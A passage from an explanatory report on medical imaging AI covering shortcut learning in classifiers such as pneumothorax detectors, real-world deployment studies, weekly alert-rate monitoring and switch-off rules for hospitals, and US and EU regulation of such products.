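| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second. The system ranked images as well in the live run as it had on stored images, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both. Kelly and colleagues had set the first threshold using images from about 2016. They blame newer machines, changes in how the human readers worked and differences between the groups of women, but they could not measure how much each contributed.

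### Live use that affected patients

Clinics in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease during patients' visits. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Conditions in the clinics affected both the nurses' work and the model's performance, and the main problem was poor photographs. When the model cannot assess a photograph, the patient may leave without a usable result, even though the model has not learned a shortcut, and a test on good archive photographs would not have predicted this problem.

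Other studies of products in clinical use have had good results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists using the AI product found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in 'real-world' setting* reports that alerts from a product that detects pneumothorax, in routine use at one institution, shortened radiologists' reporting times.

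These studies are evidence that a product can help on average, but they do not rule out hidden stratification. For a pneumothorax alert, the average reporting time matters less than the reporting time for patients without a chest drain.

### Why recalls and injury reports rarely reveal a shortcut

Regulators keep records of product recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, and of adverse events, which are reported injuries and malfunctions. These records work best for faults that a person can recognise in a single case, such as a crash or a result filed under the wrong patient. A shortcut is hard to recognise that way because one missed pneumothorax looks like any other. Somebody has to compare many missed cases to notice that few of them have a chest drain.

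Suppose 50 hospitals use a product that misses half of all untreated pneumothoraces, and each hospital has 20 such patients a year. The product misses 500 cases a year. If radiologists catch 90% of them, those misses cause no injury and nobody has a reason to file a report. The remaining 50 amount to one per hospital per year, and each looks like an ordinary mistake by the radiologist who also read the image.

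Even a filed report may not record whether the image contained a drain, which scanner produced it or what score the product gave. Reports also do not include the number of images the product processed without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. A lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that a product does not rely on shortcuts.

### What a hospital can do

A hospital cannot retrain a product, but it can test it before use. The best test images are consecutive examinations from recent months, including poor-quality images, from every machine that will send images to the product. Consecutive examinations preserve the local mix of patients, and recent ones avoid the problem that Google had with images from about 2016. A hospital considering several products can compare them fairly by running them all on the same images.

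The hospital should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each machine and software version. For a pneumothorax product, it should also compare results across the four combinations of pneumothorax (present or absent) and chest drain (present or absent), and include untreated cases from the archive.

The hospital can use the same test images to choose a threshold that suits the local prevalence. It should choose the threshold on one part of the images and check it on another. If the AUROC is close to 0.6, as in the Australian clinics, no threshold will make the product useful.

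A silent run then shows how the product performs with current patients and equipment. Kelly and colleagues saw within two weeks that the recall rate was too high, but they could not have measured sensitivity in that time. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers in each subgroup. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), Mia ran silently in Birmingham for eight months, during which the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. At that rate, the service would need 15 to 20 months to collect enough cancers for one subgroup, even if every woman screened belonged to it.

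After the product goes live, the share of images it flags is the easiest figure to monitor, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Suppose that it normally flags 10% of the 400 X-rays that one machine takes each week. The expected number of alerts is 40, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 6

With a limit of three standard deviations above the average, the hospital would check the machine if it produced more than 58 alerts in a week. If a software upgrade tripled the alert rate, as one did in Scotland, the machine would produce about 120 alerts in the first week and exceed the limit. The hospital would need to pool about five weeks of data to have an even chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 12%.

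Real weekly counts vary more than this formula assumes, because the patients change too. Kelly and colleagues found that both the system's results and the human readers' varied markedly from week to week. Plotting the two rates together helps, because a change in the patients should affect both, while a change in image processing may affect only the system's. Plotting each machine separately also helps, because the effect of an upgrade to one of five machines could be too small to notice in the total.

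A product's alert rate can stay steady even if it flags the wrong patients. In the invented hospital with 10,000 X-rays, a product that flagged only images with drains would flag 5.9% of the X-rays every month and miss every untreated pneumothorax. Someone therefore also needs to regularly review a sample of missed cases and record whether a drain was present.

The hospital should decide before the launch when to switch the product off and who has the authority to do it. A written rule might look like this:

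| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| New scanner, or new software on an existing one | Hide the product's output for that machine until a silent run gives acceptable results |
| New version of the product | Repeat the test on stored images before using it |
| Alert rate beyond the limit on one machine | Review that week's alerts, and switch the product off for that machine if the patients do not explain the change |
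| Missed case that delayed treatment | Search for similar misses and compare them by artefact and machine |
| Repeated misses in one subgroup | Stop using the product for that subgroup, or altogether if staff cannot reliably identify its members |

A hospital can switch off a classifier only if people can take over its work. Kelly and colleagues note that a service using software as its second reader would still need human second readers for images the software cannot process. A hospital that has cut staff because of the product may be unable to switch it off when its own rule requires it.

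### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market after its maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI products report performance for relevant subgroups and plan how to monitor it after sale. Such guidance is not binding, but makers are legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A maker can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which sets out how it may update the product without a new application.

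In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation obliges makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must use data that represent the intended patients and setting, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them according to the maker's instructions. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

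None of these rules specifically requires makers to test the effects of chest drains, surgical ink or scanner software. A product can therefore meet them even if nobody has compared its results with and without the artefact that matters most for its task. Hospitals should ask the maker for that comparison before buying.
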